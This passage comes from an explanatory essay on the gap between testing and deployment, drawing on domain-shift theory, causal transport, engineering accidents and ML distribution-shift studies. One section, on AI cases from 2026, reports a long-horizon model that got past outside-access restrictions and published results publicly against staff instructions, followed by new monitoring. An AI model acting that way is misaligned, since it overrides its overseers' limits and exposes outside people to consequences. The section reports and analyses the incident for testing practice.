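The proof compares the tested model with the joint model, which is the model with the smallest total of test and deployment error. In deployment, the tested model's error rate is at most the joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of D, that disagreement rate is at most D higher in deployment than in the test. In the test, the two disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their test error rates. The tested model's deployment error is therefore at most its test error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the joint model's test and deployment errors.

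The bound is loose because it assumes so little. Suppose the robot's slip detector has a test error of 2%, and the class contains two models that agree on every dry image and disagree on every wet one. If 10% of images in the test and 40% in the city are wet, D is at least 30 percentage points and the bound is at least 32%. If the makers can assume covariate shift, reweighting gives at most 8%, which is the result when every test error was on a wet image. Because D is added to the test error, the bound can support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 only if D is below a tenth of a percentage point.

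Developers can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The more often it succeeds, the greater the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tried this with models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained the models mainly on reviews of products such as books, DVDs or kitchen goods, and tested them on reviews of clothing. Models trained on more distant products made more errors, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss, so the theory could not guarantee that those models would do better than chance.

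Even these figures may have been too low, because the bound needs an upper limit on the distance, and the best classifier that developers manage to train gives only a lower one. The allowance for sampling error is a bigger problem. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each kind of product, it is nearly 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues say they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. The theory is more useful for comparing possible test settings than for certifying an error rate.

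Nobody can estimate λ without labelled data from deployment, because one of its two terms is an error rate in deployment. With enough labels to estimate it, the developers could measure the tested model's deployment error directly and would not need the bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues treat λ as negligible for the reviews, arguing that one classifier could handle all products by counting praise as positive and complaints as negative. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of English rather than on the data.

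### Identical evidence and opposite answers

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that even a cleverer calculation cannot do without such judgements. Their examples use points on a line, which can represent the brightness of paving stones.

Suppose the slip detector classifies a stone as safe if its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, is below a cutoff, and as slippery otherwise. In the test, the stones' brightness is spread evenly over the scale. Stones below 70 are dry and safe, those from 70 to 90 are wet and slippery, and those above 90 have a gritty white paint that makes them safe. The cutoff with the fewest errors is 70, which misclassifies only the painted stones, 10% of the total.

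Now the makers want to use the robot in a district where all the paving has white paint. They reweight the test so that only the painted stones count, and the detector's error rate becomes 100%. This estimate is correct if the district uses the same gritty paint. The makers can then retrain the detector on the reweighted data, which moves the cutoff to 100 and removes all the errors.

But if the district uses a smooth white paint that is slippery, the original detector is right about every stone there and the retrained one is wrong about every stone. This is the opposite of the first case, where reweighting turned a useless detector into a perfect one, yet the test data and the district's brightness readings are the same in both cases.

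Covariate shift fails for the smooth paint, because the same brightness has a different right answer in the test and in the district. Even when covariate shift holds and D is small, a detector can pass the test and fail in the district. Suppose brightness takes whole numbers from 0 to 99, every stone in the test has an odd reading and is safe, and every reading in the district is even. Any stretch of the scale contains nearly equal shares of the two sets of readings, so D is only 2 percentage points. A detector that calls everything safe makes no errors in the test. In the district, it makes no errors if all the stones are safe, but it is wrong about every stone if they are all slippery. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no reading occurs in both places.

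The two cases differ only in λ, which is zero if the district's stones are safe and 100% if they are slippery. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for any learning method and any number of labelled test inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, some set of right answers fits everything the developers have seen and gives them at least an even chance of an error of one half or more. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough if D is large.

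Also assuming overlap hardly helps. Overlap would hold even if only one test stone in a million had an even reading, but a sample of 3,000 stones would almost certainly contain no such stones.

The theorems are about training a model, but the example is just as much a problem for someone judging a finished one. Any method that estimates accuracy in deployment from unlabelled inputs must assume something that rules out one of the two cases. Often the assumption is easy to defend. Real paving doesn't alternate between safe and slippery with each step in brightness, and the paper accepts that carrying a model from one setting to another works in practice. But this confidence comes from knowing about paving and cameras. In the example, a single labelled stone from the district would show which case holds.

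### Causal diagrams

Whether white paint means the same thing in both places depends on what the paint is made of, which is a question about causes. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a way to write down causal knowledge and calculate with it. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", listing what could make a result invalid elsewhere instead of stating the assumptions that would let it carry over.

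Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To compare two places, the investigator turns this into a selection diagram by adding a square node pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both places. If every variable has a square, the diagram gives no basis for carrying a result from one place to the other.

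In one example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the only square points at age, the effect within each age group is the same in both cities. The researchers can then average the age-group effects from Los Angeles, weighted by New York's mix of ages. This is the same calculation as for wet and dry trips, and the diagram shows why it is valid.

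But suppose the trial recorded people's language skills and not their age. Language skills vary with age but don't affect the treatment or its outcome. Suppose also that these skills differ between the two cities. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the effect of the treatment may differ too, and reweighting by language skill may be the right correction. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the result from Los Angeles applies unchanged and reweighting would introduce an error. Without data on age, the researchers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

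The robot's makers would face the same problem if their log recorded open umbrellas instead of wet streets. They might find four times as many open umbrellas in the target city. They should raise their ceiling if the reason is more rain, but the original ceiling may still be right if people there use umbrellas for shade.

Some differences rule out reweighting. Suppose the target city has polished stone paving that the test city lacked. The diagram then has a square pointing directly at whether the robot stops in time. The robot's record on wet streets in the test no longer shows how it will do on wet streets in the target city, and no weighting by weather can correct for the difference.

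In medicine, people in the target city are sometimes already taking the treatment. Researchers can learn its effect from their records, as long as no hidden factor influences both who takes it and how they fare. If there is such a factor, and the way the treatment produces the outcome may also differ between the cities, the trial and the records together aren't enough to determine the effect there. The robot's makers have no records from the city because no robot has driven there.

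Pearl and Bareinboim give rules for deciding from a diagram whether a causal effect can carry over from one place to another and, if so, which formula to use. They report a proof that a result that fails the full version of this test for carrying over cannot do so without further assumptions. The investigator must supply the diagram, which requires knowing enough about both places to say where they differ.

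### The extrapolator's circle

Requiring proof that a new place is similar in the relevant ways can defeat the purpose of the test, because someone who knows enough to show this may be able to work out the answer without the test. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019) argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that the reweighting methods economists use to predict policy effects face this problem.

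One of his examples is a trial that finds better results in smaller school classes, especially with good teachers. An economist can adjust the figure for a district with fewer good teachers, but this assumes that teaching quality matters in the same way in both places. A similar assumption about extra lessons could fail. They might add to the benefit of ordinary schooling in one place and reduce it in another, where pupils who need them lose confidence because others look down on them. Reweighting by the number of pupils in extra lessons would then move the estimate in the wrong direction. To rule this out, the economist has to study how extra lessons work in the new district, and an experiment that showed this could also measure the effect of schooling directly.

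The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a solution, which he calls comparative process tracing. Investigators work out the mechanism in the place or species they can study, then compare it with the target at only a few stages. Khosrowi describes Steel's main example, aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould. It causes cancer in several kinds of animal, but the size of the effect varies widely because species break the poison down differently. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause. Steel looks for a late stage through which any effect of the poison must pass. If exposure produces the same change at that stage in humans as in animals, any differences at earlier stages have not blocked the effect.

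For the polished paving stones, that stage is the grip between wheel and stone. The braking command, the motor and the brakes can stop the robot only through the wheels' grip on the ground. The makers can drag a loaded wheel across the city's wet paving and measure the grip before any robot drives there. If the paving affects stopping only through grip, they can sort their test trips by grip and reweight them to match the grip measured in the city. They still need the test trips, because they could not work out the failure rate from grip measurements alone.

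Khosrowi thinks this strategy helps less with predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had fallen ill, so researchers could examine human evidence. But a planner usually wants to know the effect of something nobody has tried in the new place. His example is a programme that gives out free insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets prevent malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people use them for fishing. Where nobody has ever had such nets, existing survey data cannot show what people will do with them.

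Investigators can still test parts of the process. They can expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask people how they would use a net. The answers may be unreliable, since people misjudge their own future behaviour and may have reasons to mislead, but Khosrowi considers such evidence better than hoping that the two places are alike. Similarly, the robot's makers can measure the city's paving in advance, but they can only ask pedestrians how they would behave around a robot.

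Software testers have one advantage over toxicologists. They deploy the same system they tested, so they don't have to wonder whether the robot's brakes work differently in the city. The advantage is smaller with a learned model, because the same network may use different mechanisms in the two settings, relying on one feature of the images in the test and another in the city. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on large language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

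Tests also provide little evidence about the supporting factors that Cartwright emphasises if those factors never varied during testing. Suppose the robot calls a remote operator whenever it gets stuck, and the radio link worked on all 3,000 test trips. The results wouldn't show that the link mattered, and the makers may not have recorded it. If the link is missing on 5% of trips in the city, those trips lack overlap just as the snowy ones did, but reweighting by weather wouldn't reveal it. An engineer who knows how the robot works could point out the dependence, and the makers could then switch off the radio on some test trips.

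## Accidents in systems that had passed their tests

Engineers who know how a system works can often name the conditions it depends on, but they can't include all of them in a test. They usually have good reasons for what they leave out, but occasionally an omitted condition turns out to matter. After an accident, investigators work back from the failure to the test programme, so their reports often record what the engineers tested, what they left out and why.

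### Ariane 5 and the missing trajectory

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, took off on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's movements for its main computer. One was active and the other a backup with identical hardware and software, and their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

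Ariane 5's two inertial reference units ran a routine that aligned them before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this routine stayed on for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need the routine after lift-off, but its developers kept it running so that the two rockets would have the same software. One step converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The units' specification required them to shut down after any such error, and both did so within a tenth of a second of each other. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

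Testers had put the unit through environmental conditions harsher than any they expected on Ariane 5. But nobody ran it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Other engineers simulated complete Ariane 5 flights with much of the real equipment, but used software models in place of the two units.

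The engineers had planned to include the real units in the flight simulations and feed them artificial sensor signals. They dropped this plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully qualified by separate tests. The artificial signals were also not precise enough, the simulator worked in steps of 6 milliseconds while the units worked in steps of 1, and only a model could simulate a unit breaking down. The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but objected that the simulations were also supposed to check that the whole system worked together. For that purpose, it found, a less precise test with the real units would have been better. The engineers' first argument was also weakened by the fact that the tests that qualified the units had left out the trajectory.

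Engineers could have run the missing test by feeding simulated acceleration signals from the predicted flight into a unit while rotating it on a turntable. The Inquiry Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The unit's good record on Ariane 4 was no evidence on this point, because that rocket's horizontal velocity could not reach the software's limit in the first 40 seconds. More Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, since none would have covered the velocities that Ariane 5 reached. The developers had identified the conversion as one of seven that could cause an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to save computing time and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin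 of safety. For horizontal velocity, this was true only on Ariane 4.

### Starliner's mission in chunks

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital flight, in December 2019, carried no crew and failed to reach the station. According to NASA, the capsule copied the time from its rocket before the rocket had set its clock correctly for launch. Starliner's clock was wrong by 11 hours, as Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* notes. The capsule therefore did not perform the right manoeuvres after separating from the rocket.

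Boeing had tested the capsule's software together with the rocket's in two laboratories. Weitering (2020), in *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*, quotes the programme's manager, John Mulholland, on why Boeing never simulated the whole mission in one run. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, so the engineers divided the mission into "chunks" and tested those repeatedly. This was a reasonable choice. In 25 hours, a laboratory can simulate one whole mission or 25 variations of a one-hour phase. If most faults occur and can be detected within a single phase, testing the variations will find more of them.

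The clock fault arose on the launch pad and affected the capsule after separation. A test that begins at separation needs an initial clock setting, and if the testers enter the correct one, the capsule passes. As with modules that pass separate tests but fail when combined, the fault was in what one part supplied to the next.

A run from launch to docking could have revealed the clock error, but probably not the flight's other two problems. One was a mistake in the software for discarding the service module, which could have caused a collision. Engineers found it while the capsule was in orbit, when they were looking for mistakes similar to the clock error. Starliner discards that module on its way home, after such a run would have ended, so Boeing planned two long runs before each later flight, one up to docking and one from docking to landing. The other problem was radio interference, which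 a laboratory run would reveal only if engineers reproduced it.

The joint review by NASA and Boeing produced 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much flight hardware as possible. NASA also wanted emulators, which stand in for missing hardware, to resemble the real system closely enough to reveal faults. Even a complete run could produce another misleading pass if the emulator were poor.

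### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs in the kernel of Windows, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, an update caused such an error and crashed customers' machines, as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains. The company often changes what its software looks for by sending out files of matching rules, without changing the program. The definition of one type of rule listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Any rule that required the 21st value would make the program read past the end of its data and crash.

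CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule on every supported version of Windows with 12 automated cases, which staff had selected to represent normal use. It had also run a stress test under a variety of workloads, and had then released several rules of this type, which worked on customers' machines. In all of these tests and releases, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to read the missing value. More cases like these would not have exposed the fault. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, the criterion for choosing tests was reliable with respect to this fault but not valid, since every set of tests it allowed would pass.

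The choices behind these tests were sensible in themselves. The stress test was meant to put the program under load, and a rule that matches every possible value does that well. CrowdStrike ran this test once for each new type of rule and relied on a separate validator to check later rules. But the validator compared each rule with the definition, which listed 21 fields, not with the program, which supplied only 20 values. It therefore approved the rule of 19 July, the first to put a specific criterion in the 21st field.

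A single test with a specific criterion in the 21st field would have caused the crash in the laboratory. CrowdStrike now runs such a test for each field of every rule type and tests every new rule before release. It also releases new rules to small groups of machines first and waits before extending them to others, so a fault that its tests miss should crash fewer computers.

### Two AI cases from 2026

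OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an AI model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. In one incident, staff had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got past restrictions on outside access and published them in a public code repository.

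The model worked for longer in use than in the evaluations. Tests for shorter tasks had been more informative about earlier models, which usually stopped when they met a restriction. Suppose a model takes a serious unwanted action on average once in 1,000 hours. A one-hour test has a 0.1% chance of showing it, while a 100-hour task has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If the rate were constant, testers could make up the difference with many short tests. But OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the rate may rise as a task goes on, in which case only long tests will measure it.

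OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that tracks its work from start to finish. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Even these replays differed from the original situations, because the model's behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct the surroundings perfectly. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. This account comes from OpenAI itself and includes no failure rates or outside inquiry, so it shows that the earlier evaluations missed something but not how much they missed.

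The model published its results during an evaluation, so the test affected people outside the company, some of whom used the results in their own work. In July 2026 another developer, Anthropic, disclosed that some evaluations it had meant to isolate had reached real organisations. These evaluations were more like deployment than the testers believed, because the model's actions had real consequences. Testers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a test is too unlike deployment.

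Isolating a test environment lets testers give a model tasks that would be harmful elsewhere. Testers who trust the isolation have little reason to look for harm outside the environment, so the isolation itself needs to be tested. Before starting the model, testers can try to reach an outside address from within the environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

### Test like you fly

Aerospace engineers have a rule for preventing accidents like those of Ariane 5 and Starliner, "test like you fly". According to *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (White and Tilney, 2016), engineers should test a system before launch as they will use it, with the same equipment, software version, people and procedures, and the same order and timing of events. The guide distinguishes between whether a system meets its requirements and whether it can accomplish its mission. Ariane 5's inertial units could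 meet a specification that omitted the trajectory and still be unfit for the flight.

Standard spacecraft tests often differ from flight. In an acoustic test, engineers expose a spacecraft to constant noise for 60 seconds, but noise during a real ascent varies, and the ascent can last up to an hour. In a vacuum chamber, they put the spacecraft through four to eight temperature cycles, but it may go through thousands in orbit. These tests are useful for checking design and workmanship, but they don't show that the equipment, software and procedures work together during a mission.

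Nobody can reproduce every condition of space on the ground, so the rule also requires engineers to account for the remaining differences. In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues propose a procedure for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. For each planned test, engineers compare the equipment, operations and environment with those of the flight. They record each difference as an "exception", work out which faults it could hide, and look for ways to reduce the risk. Managers then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. All the exceptions go into one database, which managers can consult before they approve the flight.

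The Aerospace Corporation's *Integration & Verification Planning* likewise tells reviewers to identify each deviation and the justification or waiver for it. When engineers rule out a critical fault by analysis because they cannot test for it, the corporation's *Design Assurance* requires them to keep treating it as a risk to the whole programme, since an analysis can include only the factors they know about.

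For the delivery robot, one exception would be the radio link, which never failed during the test trips but sometimes will in the city. The makers would have to test the robot with the link down or explain why they think the difference is harmless, which people usually assume without saying so.

A list of differences between tests and deployment can include only those that somebody notices. Ariane 5's engineers knew that the flight simulations left out the real inertial reference units, and with a shared list they might have seen that the units' own tests left out the trajectory. CrowdStrike's staff did not know that the program supplied only 20 of the 21 expected values. They could still have recorded that every test had a wildcard in the last field, but only if someone had thought it worth recording.

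Operating conditions can also move outside the tested range after testing ends. On the morning the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, its two boosters were at about −4°C and −13°C, and no earlier launch had taken place below about 12°C. The commission that investigated the accident found that the booster tests had not covered the full range of operating conditions.

Managers may also know about an exception and accept it. Thruster failures on Starliner's first crewed flight left the capsule temporarily unable to dock. According to The Space Review's account of NASA's findings, tests had shown even before an earlier flight in 2019 that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits, and NASA accepted the risk. Gill and colleagues observe that programmes often accept exceptions near the end, when they have little time or money left to fix anything. They want engineers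 to write down the exceptions while they are still planning the tests.

### Selection and hindsight

An accident is strong evidence that a particular difference between test and deployment can matter, especially when investigators can reproduce the failure, as they did for Ariane 5. But accidents are poor evidence of how often systems fail after passing their tests. Nearly every system in an accident report had passed its tests, as had nearly every system that works, because engineers seldom launch one that fails them. Nobody investigates the systems that work to find out which conditions their tests left out.

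Suppose 1,000 projects skip the end-to-end test and 10 of them fail. Investigators find the omission in all 10 failures, but 990 projects skipped the test and succeeded, so the failure rate is 1%. To tell whether the omission made any difference, one would also need the failure rate of similar projects that ran the test. If that were also 1%, the test would have prevented nothing. Accident reports contain neither rate. White and Tilney based their process on investigations of failed missions, so it reflects the kinds of gap that have caused failures, but those investigations cannot show how many failures the process prevents.

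Gill and colleagues also describe realistic tests that found faults in time. Before the launch of the space station's American laboratory module, engineers powered up the whole module and ran many of its tasks together, as the crew would in orbit. The main computers crashed because engineers had tested the software in a laboratory that simulated data traffic inaccurately. They corrected the software before launch. Such cases show that realistic tests can work, but they are a selected sample too, since engineers are less likely to write about a long test that found nothing. Even a record of successful use is incomplete evidence that the tests were good enough, because a fault can go untriggered, as CrowdStrike's did for several releases.

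Hindsight makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. After Boeing had found the error, Mulholland told reporters that it was "very easy to see what we should have done". Before the flight, his engineers had to choose among many possible tests without knowing where the fault was. The Inquiry Board made a similar allowance for Ariane's reviewers, who had dealt with thousands of potential problems but missed a type of error that is hard to detect.

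To correct for hindsight, we can ask whether people who did not know about the fault would have had a reason to run the test. Nobody would have singled out CrowdStrike's 21st field in advance, but trying a specific value in every field is a routine precaution. Ariane's engineers had planned to include the real units in the simulations, which is good evidence that the idea did not depend on knowing the outcome.

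Sometimes earlier tests show how likely a skipped test was to find the fault. Before the shuttle flight STS-93, technicians plugged damaged oxygen tubes in an engine with two pins. They treated this as a standard repair and did not fire the engine again on the ground. A pin came out during the flight and damaged the nozzle. Gill and colleagues report that 19 such pins had come out in ground tests, 18 of them the first time the engine was fired. NASA could therefore have known before the flight that a single firing would expose most loose pins.

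## Experiments that score the same system twice

Accident reports can show that an omitted condition mattered, but they cover only systems that failed. Researchers who study learned models can make a cleaner comparison by scoring a finished model on its usual test and again on a changed one. Because the model is the same both times, any difference in scores too large to be chance must come from the change of test.

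### Rebuilding two standard test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two well-known test sets for image classifiers, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They followed the original procedures and tried to change as little as possible. Developers had used both test sets to choose between models for almost a decade, so the models might have become too closely fitted to those particular pictures.

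For CIFAR-10, the researchers took new pictures from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two of them labelled the pictures, as paid students had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period. They showed online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked, as ImageNet's makers had, which ones belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture. The researchers then chose new pictures whose selection frequency, the share of workers who selected a picture, matched that of the originals. They ended up with 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

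Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses allowed per picture, it dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

But the order of the models hardly changed. The model in first place on the original ImageNet set came third on the new one, the model in fourth place came first, and AlexNet, an early neural network, was 64th both times. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

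new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

A model with 80% accuracy on the original set would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 75% would get about 63%. Someone who used the original set to choose between them would have picked the better model, but would have been wrong by about 11 points if they had promised a customer 80% accuracy on similar photographs.

### Why the scores fell

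Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because it moves a score on a 10,000-picture test by only about a point either way. Recht and colleagues also doubted that the models had become too closely fitted to the old test sets. If that had happened, the newest models should have lost the most, since they followed the most rounds of tuning. Instead, each point gained on the original set came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The researchers concede that tuning could still have lowered all models' scores on the new sets by about the same amount.

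The remaining possible cause was the pictures themselves. The researchers made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. In one, they included only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. In the other, they used the ten most often selected pictures in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. The researchers had checked the labels in all three new sets by hand, yet the sampling method changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

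In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued that the new pictures were harder, despite having selection frequencies that matched the old ones, because ten workers give only a rough measurement. They compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups have the same record, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time in later flips. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out confusing pictures, while the Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr picture that eight out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have got its score by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same count.

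To check whether the two sets of pictures matched, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the sets did not match. Correcting for this difference explained all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. The rest could come from other differences between the pictures or from tuning.

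This correction explains most of the drop, but it doesn't make the original score a better forecast. A careful team matched two sets of pictures on the property they thought mattered most, and noise in their measurements still lowered the models' scores by about 8 points. The robot's makers could make the same mistake when matching their test streets to the target city. Suppose they need slippery slabs and choose them with an imprecise grip meter. Some of the chosen slabs will be ordinary ones with a bad reading, so the test will be easier than intended. Measuring the chosen slabs again would reveal this, if the makers ignored the first readings.

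### A line through thousands of models

The preserved ranking might have been peculiar to rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for it under many other distribution shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, measured each one's accuracy on new examples from its training source and on examples from a changed source, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

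For many shifts, the points lay close to a line. R², which is 1 when every point is exactly on the line, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet set and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version, neural networks, old and simple methods, half-trained networks and models trained on 1% of the data all lay on the same line. These results were much more regular than the theory of Ben-David and colleagues requires, since it only confines the new error to a band, which is wide when the two sources differ a lot.

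Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, but warn against taking it as the true explanation. Every picture has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. The probability of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose for simplicity that all pictures in a test are equally difficult. With a difficulty of 0, a classifier of skill 1 is right 84% of the time and one of skill 2 is right 98% of the time. If the difficulty rises to 0.5, they get 69% and 93%. The worse classifier loses 15 points and the better one about 4, which resembles the CIFAR-10 results, where the best model also lost the least. Miller and colleagues plot accuracies on a scale that reverses Φ, so both classifiers drop by half a unit and the points form a straight line.

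This explanation requires the same inputs to be hard for all the models. It doesn't fit robots A and B, whose ranking reversed when the share of wet trips rose, because only robot A failed more often on wet streets.

When a line exists, developers can use it to predict how a new model will do after the shift without testing it there. But to find the line, someone must already have scored several earlier models on labelled examples from the new setting. The line is therefore most useful to developers who have deployed similar models before.

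### Shifts between hospitals, regions and users

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with changes that occur in real use, such as a new hospital, wildlife camera or group of customers, rather than artificial changes such as fog added to a picture. In one, a model trained on satellite images from before 2013 classified land use in images from 2016 or later. It was right on 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, which had far fewer training images.

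An average can hide such a difference. If a test drew nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, the model would score 53%. Koh and colleagues therefore judge this model by its worst region. For a model that predicts star ratings from product reviews, they use the accuracy at the tenth percentile of users, so the model is more accurate than that for about nine in ten users. Both measures are better than an average for testing whether a model works for everyone who relies on it.

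WILDS can't show how often a change of setting lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which it caused a large drop. They also describe several datasets they left out because performance barely changed, including one for recognizing objects when driving in different places and one for judging reviews of different kinds of product. The change in product type had raised the error rates of the simpler classifiers that Ben-David and colleagues studied.

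Miller and colleagues looked for a linear relationship between ordinary test scores and scores under changed conditions in three of the WILDS datasets, and the results differed. For the satellite images, R² was 0.984, so the ordinary score predicted accuracy in the worst region very well even though that accuracy was low. For the wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another, so using one group's line to predict the other group's scores would give the wrong answer.

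For tissue samples from breast cancer patients, a model's accuracy on samples from the training hospitals did not predict its accuracy on samples from a new one. Models that were right about 95% of the time at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Half of the test samples contained a tumour, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. Showing the models strongly altered pictures during training reduced the variation in accuracy but did not remove it.

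The size of a change doesn't determine whether systems keep their ranking. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was 0.44. When they added noise of similar strength that varied from pixel to pixel in the same pattern as real pictures, R² was 0.93. They can explain this result in a simplified mathematical setting, but they have no general rule for predicting which shifts will produce a line.

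Systems that score higher than others on the ordinary test can score lower than them after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the data contain errors and many features irrelevant to the right answer. It can also happen when models learn shortcuts. Suppose one slip detector judges paving by its texture and is right 94% of the time everywhere. Another also treats open umbrellas as a sign of wet ground, which raises its accuracy to 97% in the test city. In a city where people use umbrellas for shade, the second detector might be right only 80% of the time, so makers who chose it for its higher test score would have the worse detector there.

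### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Even models built in the same way can react differently to a change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number used to generate the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values.

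The researchers then scored all the copies on the ordinary ImageNet test, on the same pictures with heavy artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
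| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores on pixelated pictures varied more than 20 times as much. If those scores follow a bell curve, about one copy in six scores below 17.3% and one in six above 22.1%. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's ordinary score and its accuracy on the damaged pictures, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably find one that does well on them.

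D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. If those models behave differently in deployment, the developer can't tell from the test which one will work there.

Underspecification differs from the case in which a model scores better on the training data by learning a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it find cancers in the data, so any copy trained to get the best possible score would learn to use them, and developers can't fix that by training more copies. With underspecification, one of the copies may already be good enough, and developers can find it by scoring them all under deployment conditions.

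The problem also occurs in models for practical use, not just in classifiers too inaccurate to deploy, such as one that is right on a fifth of pixelated pictures. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Training on more data doesn't reliably solve the problem. A larger classifier, first trained on another huge image collection, did much better on damaged pictures. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures but more on pictures with altered contrast.

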